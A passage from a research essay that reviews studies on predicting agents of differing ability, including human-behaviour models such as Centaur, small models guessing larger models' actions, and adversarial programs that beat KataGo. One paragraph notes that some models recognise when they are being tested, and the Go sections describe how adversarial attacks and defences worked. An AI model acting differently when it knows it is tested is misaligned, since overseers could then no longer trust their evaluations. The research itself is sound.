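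Some evidence supports both parts of this explanation. Models underestimated how much proper names surprise readers, and larger models underestimated it more. In several studies, restricting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times, although Thamma and Heilbron found in 2025 that giving models a fleeting memory made the fit worse. Oh and Linzen themselves call the evidence observational and preliminary.

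Oh and Linzen propose building models with more human-like memories. Developers could train them on far less text, make their memory of earlier words fade, or reward them for giving some probability to plausible cities other than Tupelo. They also want experiments that test what each reader knows and then measure how that person reads.

These findings don't show that a capable model can't predict readers, because nobody asked the models how long a person would pause. The researchers used the models' own expectations in place of the readers', just as the first chess tests used Leela's own moves. Experts make the same mistake when they assume beginners know what they know. Suppose Nadia spots an error in a budget and assumes that Paul has seen it too. She would predict him better if she knew less about accounts, but she would also do better if she asked herself what he knows.

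### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict people's choices. They fine-tuned a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrower set of data. The data, called Psych-101, cover more than 60,000 people who made over 10 million choices in 160 psychology experiments, such as gambling games and memory tests. They trained the model on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

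Centaur's predictions had a negative log-likelihood of 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Llama is far more capable in general than a specialised model such as a formula for one gambling game, but it predicted people slightly worse until it was fine-tuned on human choices. The fine-tuning added parameters equal to only 0.15% of Llama's original number.

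Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. It had trained on gambling games with two options, and on a similar game with three it scored 0.42 (lower is better), compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for a specialised model. Its skill was specific to people, however. In a set of economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%.

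Critics have questioned what these scores mean. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, so it models behaviour, not cognition. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) compared it with specialised models at predicting and generating choices, and think it is not yet ready to replace human participants. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) asks how much of its success comes from training on the same collection of experiments used for the main test. The first two criticisms matter more for psychology than for prediction, since a forecast can be accurate without explaining anything. The third matters here because an agent that can predict behaviour only in familiar situations has a limited advantage.

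Two other groups (Xie and Zhu; Liu and Ding) found signs that Centaur was using a shortcut. On the four experiments each group examined, Centaur kept most of its accuracy after they removed the instructions, or everything except the person's earlier choices. It might therefore have been continuing patterns in those choices, much as someone could predict Paul's tea from yesterday's tea without looking at the weather.

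Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this idea more thoroughly on 14 smaller models they had trained in the same way. They kept the form of each experiment and the person's past choices, but hid what the person had seen and the feedback they got. The models lost about 76% of what they had learned from training and fell below chance, so at least these models were using the content of the experiments.

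Oh and Gobet also found that, on the kinds of experiment in the training data, fine-tuning improved the score by an average of 0.19, while increasing the number of parameters from 0.6 billion to 14 billion improved it by only 0.02. With a suitable training setup, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the researchers' own copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur.

Size made more difference on 18 experiments that were new to the models. For one family of fine-tuned models, a tenfold increase in size improved the score by 0.014 on the familiar experiments and 0.104 on the new ones. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models did better on the new experiments than a 14-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning. Training on people's choices therefore helped much more than size in familiar situations, but general ability again mattered considerably in unfamiliar ones.

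### Learning to be right

Some of the training that makes language models more useful also makes them worse at predicting people. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, its developers usually train it further to follow instructions or reason step by step. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured the effect on a new dataset from 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the original model predicted people better than the further-trained version. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

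The gap has widened over time. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the original models became better at predicting people. People often answer incorrectly, so training for correct answers may have the same effect as adding tree search to Maia. The researchers don't think such training necessarily makes predictions worse, because Centaur's fine-tuning improved its predictions even on new tasks.

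In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about ability. They asked 45 models to predict what share of a group of people would choose each answer to questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. If 70% of people choose the first of two answers, a forecast of 58% would score 40.

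Larger models generally did better. Scores also correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. But extra time to reason did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it. Among larger models, those trained to follow instructions did better than those without that training, contrary to what Binz and colleagues found.

The two studies' results may differ because they tested prediction in different ways. Hu and colleagues asked the instruction-trained models what percentage of people would choose each answer. Binz and colleagues measured how likely a model was to continue a transcript with the person's actual response. A model that tends to give the right answer itself could do badly on the second test and still accurately estimate how many people get the answer wrong.

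Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, study whether language models predict people better as developers use more computing power. In 85 models that differed mainly in size and amount of training, predictions of opinions, experimental choices and later life outcomes all improved steadily. After looking at 35 larger models, the researchers concluded that greater scale would not reliably help with at least a third of the behavioural tasks. These include some choices between risky gambles, and games in which people apply what they learned in one task to another. On four of the five such tasks they examined further, fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters did no better than much smaller ones.

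Knowledge of the people being predicted mattered too. A model's general ability accounted for 60% of the variation in how well models predicted opinions in Canada but only 6% for Pakistan, which appears much less often in the training text. The best model was right 65% of the time when predicting how individual Americans would answer a survey question years later. The researchers estimated that another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times more computing power.

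Smaller models sometimes simulate people better than larger ones. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), GPT-4.1 Nano simulated people's attitudes and behaviour better than the larger GPT-4.1.

Average effects seem easier to predict than individuals. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and co-authors asked GPT-4 how a representative range of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and used the answers to forecast 476 effects. The forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. For unpublished studies, which the model could not have read about, the correlation was 0.90. A high correlation means that the forecasts were generally larger for larger effects, but they could still all be too large. It also doesn't show that the model could predict any one participant's answers.

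### Chimpanzees and matching pennies

In another 2014 study, Christopher Martin and colleagues had chimpanzees play matching pennies and two similar games against each other, and compared the results with those of people who had played against other people. Neither group talked or knew the opponent's payoffs at the start. The chimpanzees' choices were closer to the equilibrium frequencies in game theory than the people's were. The chimpanzees also responded more to the history of play and to changes in the payoffs.

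People are more able than chimpanzees at most mental tasks, but they did not play these games better. The researchers tentatively suggest that chimpanzees have kept, or get more practice in, a specialised ability to adjust to a competitor. The result supports the idea of a separate skill only indirectly. No chimpanzee played against a person, so the study doesn't show whether either could predict the other. A player can also choose at the recommended frequencies without predicting anything.

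### Capacity and training

The best defence of the ranking view is that an agent may have the capacity to model a weaker one without having learned to do so. Nobody built Leela to predict people, but the same type of network became a good predictor when trained on human games, and Llama became one after a small amount of fine-tuning. A sufficiently able agent could collect records of a rival's behaviour and train a predictor on them, as Maia's developers did.

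The evidence supports this reply, but the reply weakens the original claim. If a stronger agent first has to study the weaker one, its success depends on having something to study. Maia's networks were each trained on 12 million games, and early attempts to adapt Maia to one person needed thousands. Someone who has just met Paul, however clever, doesn't have five years of his budget meetings to learn from.

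Less able agents can also improve their predictions by studying the agent they predict. The smallest version of Maia-3 came within 2 percentage points of the largest, and a small language model matched Centaur on familiar experiments. Studying a weaker agent may therefore help a less able predictor about as much as a more able one, at least in situations like those the predictor has seen. The more able predictor keeps a larger advantage when the weaker agent faces something new, and perhaps when there are few records of that agent's behavior.

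### An experiment to decide between the views

To separate ability from training, researchers could take ten models of widely different general ability and a group of target agents that are worse than all ten at the tasks in question. They would confirm this by having every model do the tasks itself. The models would then predict the targets' choices under three conditions:

1. The researchers use each model's own answer as its forecast.
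2. They ask each model what the target will do, without showing it any of the target's past choices.
3. They ask again after showing every model the same 10, 100 or 1,000 past choices.

The agents to be predicted should include programs that behave in unusual ways as well as people. Language models are trained on so much text about people that the more able models also tend to have learned more about human behaviour. Testing them on such programs would help to separate general ability from what they have learned about people.

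If greater ability itself brings better prediction, the stronger models should lead in the second condition in nearly every domain. If it brings only the capacity to learn to predict, they should have little or no lead in the second condition but learn faster in the third, so that the gap grows with the number of examples. If predicting weaker agents is largely a separate skill, the ranking of the models should change from one domain to another, and general ability should explain little of the difference between models that have seen the same examples.

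Oh and Gobet's comparison comes closest to this design, because they varied model size and the amount of training data separately. But they did not choose tasks at which the people were worse than the models, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters is less able than a person at many things. The new experiment could also measure how many examples the weakest model needs to predict a target as well as the strongest model does with none. If ten are enough, seeing a few examples of an agent's behavior can make up for a large difference in ability. If 1,000 are not enough, the ranking view is close to right about predicting less able agents.

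## Whether less able agents can predict more able ones

By the copying argument, Nadia can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves unless she can play as well as it does. The argument doesn't settle how many moves she could predict, or whether she could tell in advance where a strong program will go wrong. An agent's moves, whether it succeeds at a task, and the final outcome are different things to predict, and a gap in ability may matter much more for some than for others.

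### What past behaviour reveals about a competent agent

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind worked out how much an observer who has watched an agent in one setting can prove about its behaviour in another. They set no limit on the agent's intelligence, but they assume that it is competent, meaning that it picks the decision it expects to bring the highest average payoff and has correct beliefs about what each decision does in the setting where the observer watched it. They call the second condition grounding.

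The agent acts on a world model, an internal account of what causes what. Several world models can fit everything the observer has seen and still give different predictions for a new setting. If one decision is better than another under all of these models, the observer can rule out the worse one. An agent is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

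### A medical AI with two possible world models

In the researchers' running example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. Nobody can see a patient's type, but the observer can see whether a patient has good blood pressure and whether the patient recovers.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
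|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no | yes |
| 2 | poor | no | yes |
| 3 | poor | yes | no |
| 4 | good | yes | yes |
| 5 | poor | no | no |

B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the observer can predict that a competent AI will give B. If every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure good, nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how the other three types respond to A or B when their blood pressure is good.

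Under one world model, A now cures only type 4 (20% of patients), and B cures everyone except type 2 (80%). Under another, A cures everyone except type 1 (80%), and B cures only types 1 and 4 (40%). Both models fit the original data exactly, but an AI would give B if it had the first model and A if it had the second.

The observer can still put limits on the AI's preference:

1. B cures types 1 and 4, and it may or may not cure the other three. Its recovery rate is therefore between 40% and 100%.
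2. A cures type 4 and fails type 1, so its recovery rate is between 20% and 80%.
3. B's lead over A is therefore at least 40 − 80 = −40 percentage points and at most 100 − 20 = 80 points.

The lead could be positive or negative, so she can't rule out either treatment. But she has narrowed the range, which would run from −100 to 100 without any data.

The range shrinks further if the new setting resembles the old one. Suppose that 80% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and that 60% of all patients both had good blood pressure and recovered when given B, compared with 30% for A. B's recovery rate with the second drug would then be between 60% and 80%, and A's between 30% and 50%. B is better under every possible world model, so the observer can predict the AI's choice exactly.

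Watching the agent in several settings can also narrow the range. But if the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, and the observer doesn't know what, she can't rule anything out.

The limits also loosen if the AI is less than fully competent or has a slightly different goal. If its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the lower limit on B's lead falls from −40 to about −55 points. If the AI has its own idea of recovery but agrees with the doctors on at least 90% of the cases they count as recoveries, the lower limit is −64. Behaviour in tests may also be a poor guide because some models recognise that they are being tested.

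None of these limits comes from a gap in intelligence. Even a brilliant observer with the same data could not tell any better which world model the AI has. The AI's competence helps the observer predict it, much as Deep Blue's skill lets Nadia predict that it will win. But the observer must know which decisions are available and have data on what each one does. If a much more able doctor came up with a treatment C that the observer had never heard of, she could not use the method to predict it.

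### Small models guessing a larger model's next action

Some of the most direct evidence on predicting moves comes from attempts to make AI agents faster. While a large model works out its next action, a smaller, faster model guesses that action, and the system starts carrying out the guess early. If the guess is wrong, the system discards the work. The share of correct guesses measures how well the smaller model, which is usually less able, predicts the larger one.

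In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tested whether faster, less able models could predict the next action of more able ones in games, online shopping and web search. The predictions were up to 55% accurate. When an agent can type any search, a blind guess would almost never be right, so the skill score would be nearly the same as the accuracy.

*Speculate While You Reason* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a guess counts only if it names the right tool and every detail of the agent's request. The best predictor among smaller models from the same family was right about a 4-billion-parameter agent 18.6% of the time on average. The agent predicted its own next request correctly only 29.1% of the time. Lower ability therefore reduced the smaller model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but even a predictor as able as the agent was wrong about 70% of the time.

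Training raised the agent's accuracy at predicting itself to 61.2%. The same network both acted and predicted, so training may have made its actions more regular as well as improving its forecasts.

The type of action can affect which predictor does better. *DualSpec* (2026) compares two ways of guessing what a large model will do after reasoning, both of which use less compute than running the large model with reasoning. A small model that reasoned came closer to the large model's search queries, but the large model without reasoning better predicted which web page it would visit after reasoning.

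The scoring rule can make predictors look better than they are. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) describes an arrangement in which several small models guess at once and a single match counts as success. If each had an independent 30% chance of being right, three of them would succeed 66% of the time. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), pairs of agents had to predict each other's actions while working together. The first scoring rule also counted a prediction as correct if it named the action the partner was already carrying out. When only the next action counted, accuracy at naming the type of action fell by 16 percentage points, a drop of more than a third from the original accuracy.

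People can also get better at finding a stronger player's moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The researchers built puzzles around ideas that appear in its play but not in human games. Four top grandmasters all did better on such puzzles after studying AlphaZero's examples. This fits the copying argument, because a grandmaster who finds more of AlphaZero's moves is also playing better chess. The experiment doesn't show how far such learning could go in ordinary games.

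### Where people expect a language model to succeed

Someone deciding whether to trust a language model with a task is predicting whether it will succeed, which doesn't require knowing what it will say. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people make this prediction. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses across 79 kinds of task.

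For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. When it did, it could badly mislead them. For example, the model Llama 2 correctly tracked the positions of football players who kept swapping places. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong.

To compare eight models, the researchers trained a small language model to imitate how people revise their estimates, then scored the estimates with this formula:

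score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the estimated probability that it will answer correctly, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them so that the maximum is 1. Someone who said "50%" for every question would get 0.5.

GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, when right and wrong answers mattered equally, and the lowest, 0.379, when wrong answers mattered 99 times as much. The eight scores in the second case were all between 0.379 and 0.392 and came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so they are only weak evidence that the most capable model was the most dangerous to rely on. All eight were well below 0.5, which is more striking than their order. On questions the models got wrong, the simulated people gave them, on average, a more than 60% chance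 of being right.

Vafa and colleagues also explain how a more capable model can be less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they come up equally often, it will get a third of the problems wrong. The user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

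These results describe how people judged models from 2023 after seeing a single answer. People who have used a model for months may predict it better, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's judgements to change as they got to know the models.

### Forecasts from an ability profile

Simple statistical models can predict a system's success much better if they have detailed information about the tasks and the system's record. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rated 16,108 test questions on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science, and scored how hard each one was to answer correctly by guessing.

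A system's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2.

For their main forecasts, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and used only the 19 numbers describing each question. The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates success as more likely on a randomly chosen question the model got right than on one it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1 and blind guessing scores 0.5. Forecasting from a model's average accuracy alone also scores 0.5, because every question gets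 the same forecast.

The average AUROC was 0.84 on tasks like those in the training data, 0.81 when the researchers held back whole tasks, and 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks, which are collections of tasks. The forecasts were well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

More capable models were not harder to predict overall:

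| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The predictor also didn't need much ability. The random forest took four seconds to train on an ordinary processor. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters to predict success from the text of each question, which took 300 hours on a specialised chip. It did as well as the random forest on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, with an AUROC of 0.79.

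The random forest relied on a capable model, GPT-4o, to rate the demands, as *Scales++* (2025) describes. But o1 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did, so in o1's case a less able system still helped predict a more able one. The forecasts also required thousands of graded answers from each system. AUROC can be high even when a forecast adds little in practice. Someone who always predicted that o1 would answer correctly would be right 84% of the time.

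Predictions worsened more for the stronger systems on new benchmarks. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason step by step, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because the tests had too few questions that were hard enough for the best models to fail. More able systems may instead be harder to predict on unfamiliar tasks, as the ranking view would suggest. Testing with harder questions would help show which explanation is right.

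Later work has mostly found new uses for the scales. *Scales++* uses them to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a full benchmark. Prunty and colleagues apply a similar method to workplace tasks. The original study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, but its 15 systems are now old, and the best of them, o1, dates from 2024.

### Weak Go programs that beat KataGo

A weak player with the right information can beat a far stronger one. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time but lose to human amateurs.

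The researchers let these programs, which they call adversaries, run any position through KataGo's neural network and see the result, but not look inside the network. Training worked as follows:

1. An adversary started with a random network and played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
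4. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers gave it a harder opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one that searched more.

The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it would not pass too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

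A second adversary, trained with 14% of KataGo's computing power, found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but did not save it:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
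|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 steps is already much stronger than the best human players. An amateur can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every amateur. Czarnecki and colleagues had found that such cycles were rare among strong programs, but their samples did not include programs trained to exploit one particular opponent.

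To save time, the adversaries usually predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so their predictions were only partly accurate. These predictions were good enough for the second adversary, but accuracy mattered more for the first. Against a KataGo that searched eight steps per move, the first adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo exactly and 15% when it ignored the search.

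KataGo had a poor model of its opponent. It had learned by playing against itself, and when it looks ahead, it assumes its opponent will play as KataGo would.

The second adversary needed information about its particular opponent. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Against KataGo, the weaker agent managed every step that Habryka thought a stronger agent would have to take to exploit its opponent.

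A person can use the same strategy without access to the network. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a leading KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough that a professional receiving it would normally be certain to win. However, he still depended on access to the network indirectly, because a program with that access had discovered the strategy.

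### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after more training it won 47% of games against a defended version that searched 4,096 steps per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo trained against it. New adversaries beat both defences:

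| Defended version | KataGo's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games needed only 6% as much computing power as KataGo. It used a new trick that involved offering KataGo a chance to give away two stones. The adversary that won 81% needed less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo. Most of the others used variations of the ring attack. People find these variations easy to recognise and defend against, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one.

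The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness arises when a program learns only by playing against itself.

The two defences that changed KataGo's training helped. With enough search, the retrained versions seldom lost to the attacks they had trained against, and the new adversaries generally won less often when KataGo searched more. But an adversary could always train against the latest version, and KataGo could not adapt during a match. The results might differ if both sides kept learning.

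### Experts' forecasts of AI performance

Forecasting what future AI systems will be able to do is a different problem, because nobody can study their behaviour yet. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records of accuracy. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems.

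According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

The problems on the test change over time, so later scores could be lower, but after this result the best score will count as at least 33%. A reader of the post also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous four leaders had solved one each, three different problems in all. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20, so luck could explain part of the surprise.

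However, FRI had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The panel disagreed a good deal, with the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% on the programming test by 2030.

This is weak evidence that people can't predict agents more intelligent than themselves. The experts were forecasting the speed of research by people and companies, not the behaviour of a particular system. Their estimates also tended to be too low, so a forecaster who noticed the pattern could correct for it.

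### The ranking view's reply

A defender of the ranking view can accept all of this evidence, because none of it shows exact prediction of a more able agent's moves in an open domain. Zhou and colleagues predicted whether a model's answers would be correct, but not the answers themselves. The Go adversaries had access to KataGo's network, which didn't change during play, and the game had fixed rules. The small models that guessed a larger model's actions were often wrong. The medical AI was predictable only if the observer already knew all of its options.

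The reply defends Vinge's principle, which is about exact prediction, but not the stronger claim that a less able agent can't predict a more able one at all, because the small models did much better than chance at predicting particular actions. Some of their success may have come from actions that any competent agent would take, like recaptures in chess. The evidence so far doesn't show how much came from these and how much came from knowing how the stronger agent differs from the predictor.

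An experiment could test whether less able predictors can forecast a more able agent's actions or only assume it will act as they would. Researchers would choose a highly capable agent doing open-ended work, such as a research project, and ask less able people and models to forecast its next action. Before each forecast, the predictors would record what they would do in the agent's place. The researchers would then score only the steps where the agent did something else. A predictor that always forecast its own choice would score zero on those steps.

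The predictors would forecast the agent's actions first with no examples of its past work, then with many, and finally with a copy of the agent they could question. The agent would also forecast its own next actions, to show how much of the difficulty does not come from a gap in ability. The researchers would score success on each task and the final result separately.

Suppose the agent could predict its own actions well, but the other predictors' scores on the selected steps fell towards zero as the gap in ability grew, in every domain and even with many examples. Then the ranking view would be right about moves, at least for predictors without a copy. If the other predictors still did well in some domains after seeing enough examples, the partial view would be right. If they did well only with a copy, the result would resemble the one in Go, where access to a copy made up for a lack of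 skill.

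## What partial prediction is worth in conflict and in cooperation

Someone who holds the ranking view can accept that weaker agents partly predict stronger ones and still doubt that this helps them. In simple games, we can calculate how much limited skill at prediction helps. An agent in a conflict gains by predicting its opponent and loses when the opponent predicts it, whereas an agent that is cooperating may benefit because the other agent can predict it.

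### Winnings per round

Suppose Nadia plays Even in matching pennies and guesses Paul's choice correctly with probability q. She shows the side she expects him to show, so she wins a penny with probability q and loses one otherwise. Her expected gain per round is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Her skill score is (q − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2q − 1, which equals her average gain in pennies.

In rock-paper-scissors, Nadia shows the sign that beats the one she expects. If her accuracy is a, she wins with probability a. If her errors fall evenly, half of them lead to a tie and half to a loss, so her expected gain is

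a − (1 − a)/2 = (3a − 1)/2

This again equals her skill score, because the baseline is one third. But if she expects rock and shows paper, she ties when Paul shows paper and loses when he shows scissors. With 40% accuracy, she gains 0.1 per round if her errors fall evenly and 0.4 if they all lead to ties. If they all lead to losses, she loses 0.2 per round even though she predicts better than chance.

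Small gains add up over many rounds. If Nadia predicts her opponent's choices in matching pennies with 60% accuracy, she has a 60% chance of winning a single round, but about a 97% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. Partial prediction is therefore worth much less to an agent that faces one decisive conflict than to one that faces the same opponent every day.

The value of partial prediction also depends on whether the predictor knows when it is right. Suppose Nadia is certain of Paul's choice in one round out of five and guesses in the rest, where she is right half the time. Her overall accuracy is 60%. If she can stake ten pennies when she is certain and one penny otherwise, she gains an average of two pennies per round. Someone who was 60% sure in every round would gain only 0.56 pennies per round with the same average stake of 2.8 pennies.

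### How a coin removes the edge

Paul can protect himself by randomising. Suppose he shows heads with probability h, using a coin that Nadia can't see. If she shows heads, she gains 2h − 1 on average, and if she shows tails, she gains 1 − 2h. When h is one half, both are zero, so nothing she knows about Paul can help her.

The coin has to be fair. If Paul shows heads 55% of the time, Nadia can gain an average of 0.1 pennies per round by always showing heads. People who try to randomise in their heads are usually more predictable than that, as Aaronson's letter-guessing program showed. At 70% accuracy, it would have won an average of 0.4 pennies per round.

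### When random numbers run short

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) studies players who don't have enough randomness for a whole match. A fair coin toss supplies one bit of randomness. A match of 100 rounds takes 100 bits in matching pennies, one per round, and about 158 in rock-paper-scissors.

Budinich and Fortnow showed that if players of matching pennies have far fewer random bits than rounds, at least one of them can always do noticeably better by changing strategy, so the game has no approximate equilibrium. Hubáček and colleagues later proved that in every two-player zero-sum game that requires randomness, the amount needed for an equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also cite Neyman and Okada's earlier result that an opponent with unlimited computing power can win an amount proportional to the other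 player's shortfall in random bits.

A player with too few random bits can stretch them with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random input into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose Paul tosses a coin 20 times and a program turns the results into 1,000 heads and tails. The 20 tosses can produce about a million different sequences. If Nadia knows the program and can check them all, then after 30 rounds there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any wrong sequence still fits what she has seen. She can then predict the other 970 rounds. If Paul had started with 256 tosses, she could not check all the possibilities and would have to find a weakness in the program to predict him.

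Secure generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can always gain something from a player who uses far fewer random bits than there are rounds. The opponent plays the safe mixed strategy while it works out the player's random input, then uses what it has learned. Their proof guarantees only a small gain because it relies on exploiting a single round. They leave open how much more an efficient opponent could win.

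### How much larger a machine must be

In game theory, how much more capable a player must be to predict an opponent that defends itself depends on how one measures ability. Neyman, in *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, counts prediction as effective if the player can, with high probability, make the best reply in most rounds, whatever the payoffs are.

One measure is the size of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state determines the machine's next move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. A machine with two states could show heads until its opponent shows tails, then show tails forever.

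Ben-Porath proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993) that a moderately larger machine gains almost nothing. If one player's machine has n states and the other's has a number polynomial in n, such as n³, the larger machine's advantage shrinks to zero as n grows, provided the owner of the smaller machine chooses it at random.

In repeated matching pennies, a machine's owner can toss a coin n times, build the results into the machine's n states, and have the machine play them in a loop. The opponent will see the loop repeat, but has to store the loop to exploit it. There are 2^n possible loops, and a machine that can store any of them needs a different state for each. With 100 tosses, that is about 10^30 states.

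A smaller machine can remember part of the loop. With about 100,000 states, 1,000 times as many as its opponent has, it could record ten of the 100 tosses, predict those ten correctly and guess the rest. It would then be right 55% of the time and gain only a tenth of a penny per round.

If the larger machine is big enough, it can win nearly every round. Ben-Porath described a machine that first identifies its opponent and then plays the best reply to it. Against opponents with n states, the number of states this machine needs grows roughly as e^(c × n × ln n), where c is a constant, which is faster than 2^n. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proved that in matching pennies, a machine whose number of states is 2^n times a polynomial in n can win all but a finite number of rounds against every opponent with n states. No machine with many fewer than 2^n states can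 do this. The paper explains that the improvement came from noticing that optimal play hardly requires knowing the whole opponent. A predictor may need to know what its opponent will do in this match, but not what it would have done in every other match.

In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) found that predictive ability does not jump suddenly at this threshold. Against an opponent with k states, a machine with about 2.001^k states can predict effectively, and one with about 1.999^k predicts only slightly less well. The paper left open how well a much smaller machine could do, say one with 1.5^k states, and how long the larger machine takes to work out its opponent. In a match much longer than k log k rounds, a sufficiently large machine will eventually predict nearly everything. Neyman has conjectured that in matches much shorter than that, even an unlimited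 predictor gains nothing.

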